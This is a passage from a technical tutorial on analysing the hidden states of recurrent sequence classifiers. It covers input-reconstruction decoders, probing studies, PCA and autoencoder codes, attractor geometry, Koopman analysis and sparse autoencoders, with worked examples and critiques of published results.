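Such a plot is not evidence about a classifier trained without the reconstruction term. That term trains the joint network to retain details of the input that an ordinary classifier can discard, and ordinary classifiers seem to discard a lot. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) estimated the mutual information between each input word and the hidden state at that word, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The estimate was higher in classifiers modified to retain more of their input than in the plain recurrent classifier. The paper concludes that the plain classifier filtered out or overwrote a large amount of information.

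Groups mean more when labels were not used in training. Sikka and colleagues trained an EEG autoencoder without labels, and it still gave different codes for recordings made before and after a stressful task. Conventional measures, such as the average duration of each activity pattern, did not show the change. This is evidence that stress alters the sequences, but it doesn't show how any particular classifier would detect stress.

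### Decoding a finished classifier

To study an existing classifier, the analyst leaves its weights alone and trains only a decoder. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the frozen classifier on many sequences and record the full hidden state after every element. Assign whole sequences to the training, validation and test sets.
2. Train a decoder to rebuild the elements x_1 to x_t from the state at step t, for every t.
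3. Score each input position separately on the test sequences. Arrange the scores by delay, the number of steps since the classifier read the element.
4. Train a sequence autoencoder with the same state size on the same sequences. Then freeze its encoder and train a fresh decoder on its states, exactly as for the classifier.
5. Train another decoder that receives only the label the classifier would give at step t.

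The autoencoder in step 4 shows how much a state of that size can hold when it is trained to recall the input. The decoder in step 5 shows how much of the input anyone could guess from the label alone. Suppose that, at a delay of 20 steps, the decoders recover 90% of the words from the autoencoder's state, 40% from the classifier's state and 15% from the label. The 50-point gap between the autoencoder and the classifier is an estimate of what the classifier has dropped, and the 25-point gap between the classifier and the label is an estimate of what it keeps beyond the label.

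The fresh decoder in step 4 matters because an encoder and decoder trained together adapt to each other. When Badger trained them together, the decoder recovered 91.8% of the tokens. A new decoder trained on the same kind of encoder, after the encoder was frozen, recovered the 77.0% mentioned above. Badger does not consider this a substantial underestimate, and a score based on the loss fell only from 0.968 to 0.952. But the 15-point difference in token recovery is too large to ignore. An analyst who compared a jointly trained autoencoder with a frozen classifier would wrongly attribute this difference to information the classifier had dropped.

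In step 5, the decoder should receive the classifier's own answer, not the correct label. The readout computes that answer from the state, so the state must contain the answer, but it may not contain the correct label. Whether the decoder uses the label it receives is also worth checking. *Variational Autoencoders for Semi-supervised Text Classification* reports that a standard LSTM decoder tended to ignore its label input. If the decoder ignores the label, the classifier will appear to keep more information beyond the label than it does.

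The decoder can be feedforward instead of recurrent. *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures* trains a separate feedforward network for each layer and each delay, so one network predicts the character read two steps ago, another the character read three steps ago, and so on. An error at one delay can't affect the predictions at others. But no network can use the others' predictions, which might help distinguish between two likely characters.

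### A memory with only four states

Suppose a classifier that accepts strings without "000" stores no more than it needs. Its final state records only which of four situations applies: the string contains "000", or it doesn't and ends in no zeros, one zero or two zeros. A decoder given only this state can produce at most four different strings, so it can exactly rebuild at most 4 of the 256 possible strings of eight zeros and ones, or 1.6%. If the state recorded only "accept" or "reject", the maximum would be 2 of 256, or 0.8%.

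Scoring each position separately gives more detail. The best guess for the failed strings is 00000000, because zeros outnumber ones at every position. For the other three situations, the best guesses are 11111111, 11111110 and 11111100. A decoder given only the label does best by guessing 11111111 for "accept" and 00000000 for "reject". Counting the strings in each situation gives the following accuracies.

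| Decoder's input | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 55% | 61% | 67% | 63% | 63% | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| Four-state memory | 55% | 61% | 67% | 63% | 63% | 67% | 70% | 82% |

The two rows differ only in the last two positions, where the four-state memory records how many zeros the string ends in. The label alone accounts for the scores of about 60% on the earlier symbols, so they are not evidence of a faint memory of those symbols.

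If a decoder did better than this on a trained network, the network's state would have to store more than the task needs. For example, a decoder that rebuilt 128 of the strings exactly would show that the states distinguish at least 128 cases. This would not be surprising for a GRU, whose state can vary within one situation.

The ceiling holds only if the decoder runs on its own outputs, because feeding it the true previous symbols would let it produce more than four strings. The ceiling equals four divided by the number of strings tested, so testing on 64 held-out strings would raise it from 1.6% to 6.3%.

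### Probes of autoencoder codes

A probe is a small model that learns to predict one chosen property from a state or code, rather than reconstruct the full input. The early studies of sequence-autoencoder codes relied on probes, and they show how much the result depends on the kind of probe used.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained LSTM autoencoders with codes of 100 to 1,000 numbers on a million Wikipedia sentences. Their probes had one hidden layer and predicted three properties.

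- For length, the probe chose between eight ranges, where always choosing the most common one would be right 20.1% of the time. With enough dimensions it was right 82% to 87% of the time, and codes of more than 300 numbers brought little improvement.
- For word content, the probe received the code and a word vector and decided whether the word was in the sentence. Accuracy generally rose with code size up to 750 numbers and fell at 1,000.
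- For word order, the probe received the code and the vectors of two words from the sentence and decided which came first. It reached 91% with 1,000 numbers, against 50% for guessing, although 500 numbers were already nearly as good.

The drop in word content at 1,000 numbers is odd because the autoencoder's reconstructions kept improving. Adi and colleagues suggest that the larger decoder predicted text well enough to need less from the code. When they shuffled the words of each sentence, the probes did about as well as before, but the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell from 32.5 to 8.2. The decoder evidently relied on normal word order much more than the encoder did, which supports their explanation.

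A further experiment tested whether the probe needed the code at all. An average of a sentence's word vectors contains no word order, yet a probe given this average judged the order of two words correctly 70% of the time. Removing the average lowered its accuracy by only about three points, so the probe was mostly relying on the tendency of some English words to come before others. Removing the LSTM codes caused a large drop, so those codes did contain word order.

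*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) compared encoders trained for different tasks. Its LSTMs read each sentence in both directions, and the code was built from either the last states or the largest value each unit reached. In the word-content test, the probe had to pick out which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. The table gives results for codes built from the largest values.

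| Training of the encoder | Length (six ranges) | Word content (1,000 words) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 73.3% | 88.8% |
| Rebuild the sentence | 99.1% | 17.5% |
| Translate into French | 80.1% | 58.3% |
| Classify how two sentences are logically related | 71.7% | 87.3% |

The autoencoder's codes were the best for length and by far the worst for word content, although it was trained to reproduce the words. With last-state codes, it again scored below the untrained encoder on word content, at 23.3% against 43.8%. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stored the words in a complex form that the probe could not extract. Their word-content probe was a logistic regression, which can only use weighted sums of the numbers in the code.

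These figures probably mean that word identity was easier to extract from the sentence classifier's code than from the autoencoder's, not that its code retained information about far more words. Ease of extraction is still of interest, because a classifier's readout is also linear. It also affects classification from frozen codes. A classifier trained on the autoencoder's frozen codes labelled the sentiment of film reviews correctly 68.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for one trained on an untrained encoder's codes. Dai and Le may have gained from an autoencoder because they kept training the encoder itself.

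### Newer tests on frozen language models

More recent work rebuilds the whole input, usually from the hidden states of language models. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, studied Mamba, a family of language models that carry a fixed-size state from token to token. They froze each model, passed its final state to a second copy initialized with the same weights, and trained that copy as a decoder to reproduce the original text. They trained a separate decoder for each text length, from 4 to 256 tokens.

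For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap between the original and rebuilt text (ROUGE F1, out of 100) fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Its reconstructions of 256-token news texts left out 50.8% of the numbers, a higher rate than for any other part of speech. The largest model tested left out 22.7%. When the input was 256 randomly chosen number tokens, the smallest model's overlap score was only 0.5.

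Hossain and colleagues conclude that Mamba tends to forget numbers, and they link this to how rarely each number occurs in its training text. The decoder could also explain the result, because it began as a trained language model and can predict many ordinary words from context but seldom a number. Even if the state held equally little about both, numbers would be missing more often from the reconstruction. Testing a decoder with no access to the state would show how much this prediction contributes. They acknowledge that decoder errors may be mixed up with lost information, but respond that the method reproduced earlier findings. Those findings concerned text length, model size and token position, so they give less support to comparisons between kinds of words.

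The paper's text reports that tokens at the beginning of a sequence go missing up to six times as often as those at the end, while the caption of the corresponding figure reports more errors at later positions. These could both be true if the text counts missing tokens and the caption counts tokens in the wrong position. If a decoder skips one word and gets everything else right, only one word is missing, but every later word is in the wrong position.

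Results from language models also may not fully apply to classifiers, because a language model has to predict many different words and a classifier only one label. Even so, Badger's decoders recovered just 5.5% of 512 tokens from an encoder trained to predict the next token, against 4.7% from the untrained one. We might expect a classifier to keep no more than that, but this has to be measured for each network.

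### What high and low scores mean

A decoder's loss limits how little the state can contain. If H is the average uncertainty about the input before seeing the state, and L is the decoder's average negative log-likelihood, then

information in the state about the input ≥ H − L

For the eight-symbol strings, H is 8 bits. The label carries 0.98 bits and the four-state memory carries 1.81 bits. An average loss below 8 − 1.81 = 6.19 bits per string would show that the hidden state holds more information than the four-state memory. This test is still valid when the decoder receives the true previous symbols.

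The inequality works in only one direction, so we can infer little about the state from a poor decoder's high loss. Before concluding that a classifier has dropped something, the analyst should check whether a larger decoder and more training data improve the score. *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures* found that decoders recovered less of the past from the deeper layers of a four-layer language model. Doubling the depth of those decoders raised recall by less than 5%, so a weak decoder was probably not the main cause, though a different kind of decoder might still do better.

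A high score shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a classifier for the "000" task could have an extra unit that stores the first symbol but has no connection to the readout or the other units. A decoder would recover the first symbol every time, even though deleting the unit would never change the classifier's answer.

A GRU trained on Shakespeare is a less extreme example. The decoders recovered earlier occurrences of "q" comparatively well, although the network was poor at predicting when "q" would come next. They recovered "y" less well, although the network was better at predicting it. Across characters, memory and prediction were poorly correlated, so an analyst can't infer what a network does well from what its hidden state retains well. The memory of "q" may still have been useful, since it could help to predict other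 letters, such as the "u" that usually follows.

To test whether a classifier uses a piece of information, the analyst has to change the input or the hidden state and see how the output changes. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) set either the early or the late part of each input to zero and measured the accuracy of a recurrent classifier with its weights fixed. Early in training, the classifier relied on the first part of the sequence as a shortcut. Its reliance later shifted towards the end, and the fully trained classifier needed both parts.

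Blanking inputs can also mislead. A sequence of zeros may be unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy can fall for that reason alone. If two parts of a sequence carry the same evidence, removing one may change nothing even though the classifier normally uses both. Blanking also tests the role of the input, not of the hidden state that the decoder reads. If a decoder recovers the first ten words of each review and blanking them leaves every answer unchanged, the classifier has stored words that it did not need for those reviews. Testing whether it uses the stored copy requires changing the state itself.

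## Describing recorded hidden states with a few numbers or a few active features

An analyst can fit a state autoencoder to the recorded hidden states to study how the network arranges the information it retains. A decoder that rebuilds the input can show only how much of the sequence is retained. If two or three numbers are enough to rebuild a state of 256 numbers, the analyst can plot every recorded state and trace how the state changes with each word of a sentence.

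Most published work of this kind on recurrent classifiers used principal component analysis (PCA) rather than a trained autoencoder, and this linear method has worked well. The procedure below therefore starts with PCA and adds a trained encoder only where it helps.

### Recording the states

The record should include every recurrent layer and, for an LSTM, both the hidden state and the cell state. Fitting a separate autoencoder to each layer is usually easier at first, because a joint code can mix one layer's information about individual words with another layer's information about the classifier's decision.

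Recording the hidden state at every step shows how the decision develops, while recording only the last step shows what the readout receives. Every sequence starts from the same state, usually all zeros, so the early states of all classes lie close together, and pooling them with the late ones makes the classes look less distinct. Pooling also gives long sequences more weight, since a 500-word review supplies ten times as many states as a 50-word one. Drawing the same number of states from each sequence weights them equally.

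Software processes sequences in batches and pads the shorter ones with a blank symbol so that all have the same length. Unless the software skips the blanks, the network keeps updating its state, and the record includes states that only show how the network responds to blanks. For a 200-word review padded to 1,000 steps, 80% of the recorded states come from padding. The analyst should drop these states, but keep the last one if the classifier gives its answer only after the padding, because the readout uses that state.

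Whole sequences are again assigned to the training, validation or test set, with near-duplicate texts kept in the same set. The validation set is used to choose the width of the code, and the test set is used to measure the error given in the final report.

Scaling matters because squared error gives more weight to units with larger values. An LSTM's output values lie between -1 and 1, but its cell values have no such limit, so the cell can dominate a code fitted to both. Dividing each unit by its own standard deviation gives all units equal weight, but it also magnifies units that hardly vary and may carry only noise. A compromise is to subtract each unit's mean, then divide the output vector by one number and the cell vector by another, so that the two vectors have the same total variance. These means and divisors should come from the training states alone.

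### Choosing the width of the code

The analyst fits PCA with one component, then two, then three, and measures the unexplained variance on the validation states:

unexplained variance = Σ ||h − ĥ||² / Σ ||h − h̄||²

Here ĥ is the rebuilt state and h̄ is the mean state. A perfect code scores 0, and a code that always returns the mean scores 1. Some papers divide by the squared length ||h||² instead, which can make a poor code look good. If the states all have a length of about 10 and lie about 1 unit from their mean, always returning the mean gives a relative error of only 1%.

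Next come autoencoders of the same widths, each trained from several random starts. Suppose they leave the following shares of the variance unexplained.

| Width of the code | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 34% | 14% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Autoencoder | 15% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The autoencoder's error nearly levels off at two units and PCA's at three, probably because the states lie close to a two-dimensional surface that bends through a third dimension. If both methods had levelled off at the same width and error, the trained encoder would have added nothing, and PCA would be the better choice because its code is easier to read. An improvement over PCA should count only if it is larger than the spread in error between random starts.

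It helps to estimate the bottleneck's width in advance. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that word counts could predict the dimension of a text classifier's hidden states. They counted how often each word occurs in each class and applied a singular value decomposition to the table of counts. The number of directions needed to describe the table matched the number that the networks used. The match depends on training, because a strong penalty on large weights can reduce the number of dimensions the networks use and a weak one can increase it.

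Aitken and colleagues also compared several measures of dimension on networks trained to sort artificial phrases into two to ten classes. The two simplest came closest to the theoretical prediction. One is the number of principal components needed to reach 95% of the variance. The other is the participation ratio, which needs no threshold:

PR = (Σ μ_i)² / Σ μ_i²

where μ_i is the variance along component i. Three equal variances give exactly 3, and variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. A fixed threshold becomes unreliable as the number of classes grows. With 20 equally important directions, each holds 5% of the variance, so 19 of them already reach 95% and the count is one too low.

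### States on a curved surface

PCA can only fit flat surfaces, so it needs extra components to describe states that follow a curve. Suppose the states lie evenly along a half circle, at the points (cos θ, sin θ) with θ between 0 and π. The horizontal coordinate has a variance of 0.5 and the vertical one a variance of 0.095, so the best linear code with one number keeps 84% of the variance. An autoencoder that stores θ can rebuild every state exactly from that one number.

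The more compact code is harder to interpret. Raising a PCA coordinate by 0.1 always moves the rebuilt state by the same vector, so it always changes each class score by the same amount. The effect of raising θ by 0.1 depends on its starting value. For example, a class score that increases with the vertical coordinate rises with θ along the first half of the curve and falls along the second. Training also doesn't determine how the code is spaced. An autoencoder that stored θ³ instead of θ could rebuild the states equally well with a suitable decoder, so equal distances in the code need not correspond to equal distances between states.

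One can check for curvature without an autoencoder by applying PCA to a state and its nearest neighbours, repeating this at many places, and averaging the participation ratios. For the half circle, the ratio is about 1.37 over all the states but close to 1 within a small neighbourhood. In the artificial tasks that Aitken and colleagues studied, the global measures fitted the predictions better than this local one, so there was little sign that curvature distorted the global measures. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did find a curve among the states at which their sentiment networks come to rest. They measured positions along it with locally linear embedding, a nonlinear method that preserves the relations between neighbouring points. These positions agreed well with those from PCA, so the curve was probably gentle.

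### Reading the code

The first plot to make shows the code after each word of a few sequences, joined into trajectories, with the final codes of many other sequences in the background. Two versions are useful, one coloured by the correct class and the other by the classifier's answer. Where the two colours differ, the classifier is wrong, and the trajectory may show the word at which it began to go wrong.

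The axes of the plot are hard to interpret until the analyst relates them to the class scores. With PCA, the analyst can draw the rows of the readout matrix on the plot as arrows, and a state further along a class's arrow has a higher score for that class. A nonlinear code has no fixed arrows, so the analyst can instead lay a grid over the plot, decode each grid point into a full state and apply the readout to map the classifier's answer in each region. The map is reliable only near recorded states, because the decoder was not trained elsewhere.

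An analyst can find out what a code unit does as words arrive by averaging its change over every occurrence of a word, as Ming and colleagues did with hidden-state units. If the unit rises for "superb" and falls for "dull", and each word changes it by about the same amount wherever it occurs, the unit is adding up evidence. If the size of the change depends strongly on the previous code, the unit's response depends on context, which a single average will hide.

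Analysts should measure how well clusters are separated as well as plot them, because common algorithms such as K-means return as many clusters as requested, whether or not the data contain any. The silhouette score is one measure of this. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster, and the score is (b − a)/max(a, b). A score near 1 means clear separation, and a negative score means the point lies closer to another cluster than to its own.

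### Shared axes for an encoder and a decoder

Comparing two sets of states requires putting them on the same axes. In *Clustering and Recognition of Spatiotemporal Features Through Interpretable Embedding*, Su and Shlizerman (2020) did this for networks that read a sequence with one GRU and generate a sequence with another. They stacked the encoder and decoder states in one matrix and used its singular value decomposition, rather than an autoencoder, to find a single linear projection for both. They tested the method on two networks, neither of which was a classifier. In a small test, the network was a sequence autoencoder that reproduced circles and ellipses. In the main experiment, the network read 50 frames of human movement and predicted the next 50.

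The network had 1,024 units and learned 15 kinds of movement, such as walking and sitting, without labels. Su and Shlizerman clustered its states and compared the clusters with the true movements using the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for perfect agreement and about 0% for chance-level agreement. The table gives the scores after 4,000 training steps.

| States | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions | All 1,024 |
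|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 54.9% | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| Decoder | 90.8% | 96.3% | 99.1% |

Ten dimensions kept nearly all of the grouping, but three lost much of it in the encoder. A three-dimensional plot of the encoder would therefore have understated how well the network separated the movements. Part of the gap between the encoder and decoder rows may arise because every encoder trajectory starts at zero and takes time to move away, while the decoder starts where the encoder finished. The same effect will appear whenever an analyst pools a classifier's early and late states.

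The decoder's clusters were most distinct at about the point in training where the error on held-out data was lowest, and became less distinct as the network began to overfit. But clustering the raw joint positions gave a score of 75.3%, almost the same as clustering the full encoder states, so the encoder's grouping at this stage is weak evidence that the network had learned to tell the movements apart.

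### Lines, triangles and squares

The best-understood recurrent classifiers add up evidence. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted the hidden states of sentiment networks and also studied how a network holds its position between informative words. They searched for approximate fixed points, states that hardly change when the input is blank, by minimising the squared distance between a state h and the next state F(h, 0) from many starting points. About 500 such points lay along a line that pointed in nearly the same direction as the readout weights. They call this a line attractor. If the state drifts off the line, it returns within a few steps, but its position along the line stays the same until another informative word moves it.

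How long it stays depends on the eigenvalues of the network's update near a fixed point. An eigenvalue λ is the factor by which a small displacement in one direction changes at each step, and its time constant is

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

After one time constant, τ steps, about 37% of the displacement remains. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two about 100. Over an average review of 175 words, the slowest direction retains 84% of the first word's contribution, and the next two each retain 17%. Positive and negative words pushed the state along the slowest direction, so the network was in essence counting them.

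Aitken and colleagues extended this work to other kinds of classification, again using PCA rather than an autoencoder. One of their artificial languages has one evidence word per class and one neutral word. The correct class is the one whose evidence word occurs most often. With three classes, over 97% of the variance lay in two dimensions, and the states filled an equilateral triangle. Each evidence word moved the state towards one corner. Networks that sorted real news articles into three topics produced a less regular triangle, in which "football" moved the state towards the corner for sport.

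Three classes need only two dimensions because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The network can therefore discard the total and keep two relative scores. With N classes, it can keep N − 1, and the shape is a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. Other kinds of task gave other shapes.

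| Task | What the network tracks | Shape of the states |
|---|---|---|
| N classes, exactly one correct (news topics) | N − 1 relative scores | Simplex with N corners |
| Three or five ordered classes (star ratings) | Roughly, sentiment and intensity | Region of a plane |
| N independent labels (emotions in a comment) | N separate scores | Hypercube, which is a square for N = 2 |

The number of classes alone is not enough to predict the width. Five unrelated classes would need four dimensions, but in networks that predicted one to five stars, two dimensions held more than 98% of the variance. One number was not enough because "okay" is evidence for three stars, while a mixture of strong praise and strong criticism may call for a different rating even if the two cancel out. For independent labels, the network does need the totals because it must decide yes or no for each label. The real emotion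 data gave the expected square only after Aitken and colleagues balanced the number of examples.

### Intent detection

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, found a somewhat different result for short commands to a voice assistant. They trained small recurrent networks to recognise seven intents, such as asking for the weather or rating a book, and used PCA and K-means rather than an autoencoder. The simplex for seven intents would need six dimensions, but for every size of word vector they tried, they found a hidden layer that needed fewer and was no less accurate.

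Six dimensions are necessary if the network has to compare seven running totals, but not if each sentence contains evidence for only one intent. Two dimensions could then be enough, because seven readout vectors can point in different directions around a circle, and each gives the highest score to states that lie in its own direction. The networks did use something like this arrangement. As they read sentences, their hidden states moved outwards from the starting state to separate clusters at roughly equal distances from it, and each cluster lay in nearly the same direction as one readout vector.

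The fixed points also differ. A GRU with 16 units had only three stable fixed points for its seven intents, along with several saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. If such a network kept running on blank input, its state would probably drift towards one of the three stable points and lose some of the distinctions between intents. The commands are short enough for the readout to classify them before this happens, but the drift gives analysts another reason to leave out states recorded during padding.

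The same researchers later studied a much less balanced dataset of flight enquiries. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained a GRU with 64 units and evaluated it on 16 intents. One intent, asking about flights, made up 74% of the data. PCA needed nine components to explain 95% of the variance. The frequent intents formed clear clusters, while most of the rare ones overlapped in one dense region.

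Their analysis separates two ways a class can fail. The network may not group the class's sentences together, which is measured by the silhouette score, or the class's readout vector may point away from them, which is measured by the cosine between the vector and the cluster's centre. Questions about flight numbers formed a reasonable cluster, with a silhouette score of 0.56, but their readout vector was poorly aligned with it, with a cosine of 0.57. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.40. Questions about aircraft had a negative silhouette score but a well-aligned readout vector, with a cosine of 0.91, and their F1 score was 0.71.

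The distinction is useful, but the evidence for individual classes is weak because the test set had only eight questions about flight numbers and nine about aircraft. PCA may also make rare classes look more mixed than they are, since a direction that separates six sentences from the rest adds little to the total variance. The silhouette scores were computed after PCA, so some of the separation may lie in the 5% of the variance that it discarded. Repeating the measurement on the full states, or fitting PCA to an equal number of sentences from each class, would show whether PCA hid some of the separation.

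### One slow component or four

Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, argue that the line attractor is too simple an account of sentiment. Koopman theory represents a nonlinear system as a linear one acting on functions of its state. The linear system needs infinitely many dimensions, so in practice researchers approximate it with a finite matrix. Naiman and Azencot expressed the recorded states in the axes of a singular value decomposition, then used least squares to find the single matrix C that best maps each state to the next. Both steps are linear, and neither uses an autoencoder.

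Naiman and Azencot applied the method to a 256-unit GRU trained on IMDB film reviews, using its hidden states from 64 test reviews. Four eigenvalues of C had a magnitude above 0.99: 0.9999, 0.9965 and the complex pair 0.9942 ± 0.0035i. A component with the first eigenvalue takes about 46,000 steps to shrink to 1% of its size, and the complex pair takes about 790. Naiman and Azencot interpret the first two components as tracking positive words and the other two as tracking negative words. The readout classified all 64 reviews the same way when they kept only the first two components, and the opposite way when they kept only the other two. Another component, which decays faster, responded to phrases such as "not bad".

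The two accounts are closer than the numbers one and four suggest. Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied only the slowest direction and said that others probably contribute. A time constant of 100 words corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.990, so the second and third directions of their LSTM lie very close to the cut-off that Naiman and Azencot used. Both accounts could also be right about what the network counts. For example, a network might store the number of positive words, p, and the number of negative words, n, as separate totals, while its readout uses only p − n. The hidden states would then have two dimensions, only one of which would be visible in the output.

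A simple experiment would help determine whether the network stores only the difference between the positive and negative word counts, as a position on a line, or a separate total for each. The analyst writes one review with ten positive and eight negative words and another with two positive words and no negative ones, so the difference is 2 in both, then adds neutral words until the reviews are the same length. If the network stores only the difference, the two reviews should end in nearly the same hidden state. If it stores separate totals, their final states should be far apart, even if the classifier gives both reviews the same score.

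The padding makes the four components harder to interpret. The reviews in this analysis were all padded to 1,000 steps, although fewer than 2% of IMDB reviews have as many as 800 words. For most reviews, a large part of the data used to fit C was therefore recorded while the network received blank input. States that barely change under blank input produce eigenvalues close to 1, whether or not the network uses those directions to remember words. Refitting C to only the unpadded steps would show how many of the four components remain.

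The relative error for the sentiment network was 0.095, which is an average of squared distances divided by squared lengths. Its square root is 0.31, so the predicted state typically missed the true one by nearly a third of its length. Some error is inevitable, because C predicts the next state without receiving the next word. The 0.095 is not directly comparable to the error of around 10% that Maheswaranathan and colleagues report for their linear approximations, because theirs is not squared. They also gave their approximations the next word and used a different approximation near each fixed point.

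Both figures are for predictions one step ahead. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran their approximation over whole reviews, the errors accumulated, and it classified much less accurately than the LSTM. Naiman and Azencot report that their predicted states gave the same answer as the real network in more than 99% of cases, but each of those predictions also starts from a true state. If the padding follows the text, the state has almost stopped changing by the end, so predicting it one step ahead is easy.

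It is also unclear how much the components for phrases like "not bad" contribute to accuracy. On Yelp, a GRU trained by Maheswaranathan and colleagues was right 95.8% of the time, against 93.4% for a model that only counts words, an improvement that word order could explain. On IMDB, the word-counting model did better than the GRU, at 88.5% against 86.9%.

The second network that Naiman and Azencot analysed is an LSTM autoencoder trained to reconstruct normal heartbeats from electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. It has no layer that produces class scores, and instead labels a heartbeat abnormal if the reconstruction error exceeds 26. The relative error of the linear prediction was 0.0056, much lower than for sentiment. Taking the square root gives an error of about 7.5% of a state's length. Each of the four main pairs of components corresponded to a part of the normal heartbeat, such as its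 highest peak. These components describe how an autoencoder stores a waveform, so they are not evidence about how an ordinary recurrent classifier separates two classes.

### Sparse autoencoders

The classifiers described so far seem to store only a few quantities at a time. A sparse autoencoder is meant for networks that represent hundreds of possible features, such as topics, names or grammatical constructions, only a few of which appear in any one sentence.

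For a hidden state h, the usual form is

a = ReLU(W h + c)

ĥ = b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + ... + a_m d_m

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code a has m units, often several times as many as h has dimensions. Each unit i has a direction d_i in the state space, and the decoder rebuilds the state by adding up the directions of the active units in proportion to their activity. One way to keep most units at zero is to penalise their total activity:

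L = ||h − ĥ||² + λ (a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_m)

The directions must have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, training could make the penalty negligible by making every activity tiny and every direction long. Even then, the penalty makes the activities too small. If a state lies at a distance x from b along a single direction, the loss for an activity a is (x − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = x − λ/2. With x = 1 and λ = 0.2, the activity is 0.9 instead of 1.

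The top-k rule avoids this problem. The encoder computes every unit's activity, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no penalty. For example, a state of 256 numbers might be encoded with 2,048 units and k = 16, so that each state is described by the indices and activities of 16 units. The drawback is that every state has the same number of active units, whether it follows a single word or a long, complicated sentence.

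The three-class triangle shows how a sparse autoencoder can help or mislead. The directions from the triangle's centre to its corners are 120 degrees apart, and every point in the plane is a sum of non-negative amounts of at most two of them. A sparse autoencoder with three units and k = 2 can therefore reconstruct the plane exactly. It might describe a state as "0.6 sport and 0.2 business", which is easier to read than two PCA coordinates. But with 50 units and k = 1, training can spread 50 directions around the plane. The error will be small and each unit will respond to a distinct set of sentences, even though the network keeps only two quantities. Finding many units with plausible descriptions is therefore not evidence that the state contains many features. PCA provides a partial check, because if a few components explain nearly all the variance, a sparse code with many units is probably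 dividing a low-dimensional space into pieces.

Sparse codes have one advantage over narrow nonlinear ones. Their decoder is linear, so if the readout is linear too, the class scores split into separate contributions. For the last hidden state,

U h = U b + Σ a_i U d_i + U (h − ĥ)

If U d_i has the value 0.5 for the class "sport" and the unit's activity is 2, the unit adds 1 to the score for sport. The last term is the part of each score that comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The formula covers only the last step, so it leaves out how a unit that is active earlier affects the answer through later updates.

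To interpret a unit, the analyst usually collects the sequences and steps at which it is most active. The collection should also include examples of weaker activity, because a unit whose strongest examples all concern football may respond to many other things at lower levels. In a recurrent network, neighbouring states are similar, so a unit that switches on at one word may stay on for the next twenty, and most of its examples will then come from words that did not activate it. The steps at which its activity rises sharply are more informative.

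### Evidence from recurrent language models

Work that applies sparse autoencoders to recurrent networks concerns language models, such as Mamba and RWKV, not classifiers. Both model families have a fixed-size state, but their design differs from an LSTM's in ways that affect which vectors an analyst can record. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) distinguish the recurrent state from the residual stream. The residual stream is a vector that passes up through the layers at a single token, and each layer adds to it. Only the recurrent state passes from one token to the next. Mamba has two state arrays in each layer, and version 5 of RWKV stores its state as a set of matrices.

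A sparse autoencoder fitted to the residual stream describes what the model is computing at the current token, which may differ from what it has stored in memory. Young's WriteSAE avoids this problem by working on the updates to the matrix state itself.

Experiments by Paulo and colleagues, which did not use sparse autoencoders, give some evidence of how far the residual stream and the recurrent state overlap. They took pairs of answers, one showing a certain behaviour, such as making up facts, and one not, and averaged the difference between the model's vectors for the two. Adding this average difference back while the model was running raised or lowered the likelihood of the behaviour. The method worked on the residual stream and on the state, but applying it to both at once had less effect than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest that changing the residual stream already changes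 the state. If so, an analyst can learn something about the state from features found in the residual stream, but not how long the model keeps each feature.

They also translated each layer's residual stream into a prediction of the next token. In Mamba's early layers, the result was mostly the token that the model had just read, because Mamba uses the same weights to read tokens in and to write them out. An analyst who fits a sparse autoencoder to an early layer might likewise find many units that only indicate the current word.

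In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic described natural-language autoencoders, in which the bottleneck is text. One model turns a vector from a language model into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. A person can read the description without working out what each unit means. However, the reconstruction error measures only how well the description works as a whole, so the description can include false statements if the rest of the text is enough to rebuild the vector. Anthropic built the method for language models, whose vectors largely concern the text they are processing. It might not work as well for a small classifier of sensor readings, whose states may have no natural description in words.

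No published study appears to have applied either method to the hidden states of an LSTM or GRU classifier. For a classifier with a few exclusive classes, a sparse code may well reveal little that PCA does not. Sparse codes are more promising for classifiers with hundreds of labels and for networks that were trained to predict text before being trained to classify, whose states may still hold many features that the labels do not require.

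## Turning hidden states into a finite-state machine

A classifier for strings without "000" only needs to distinguish four situations. A discrete code can describe such a network more completely than a continuous one. The description consists of a list of states, a label for each state, and a table giving the next state for each state and input symbol. Together these form a Moore machine, which a person can use to classify any string by hand.

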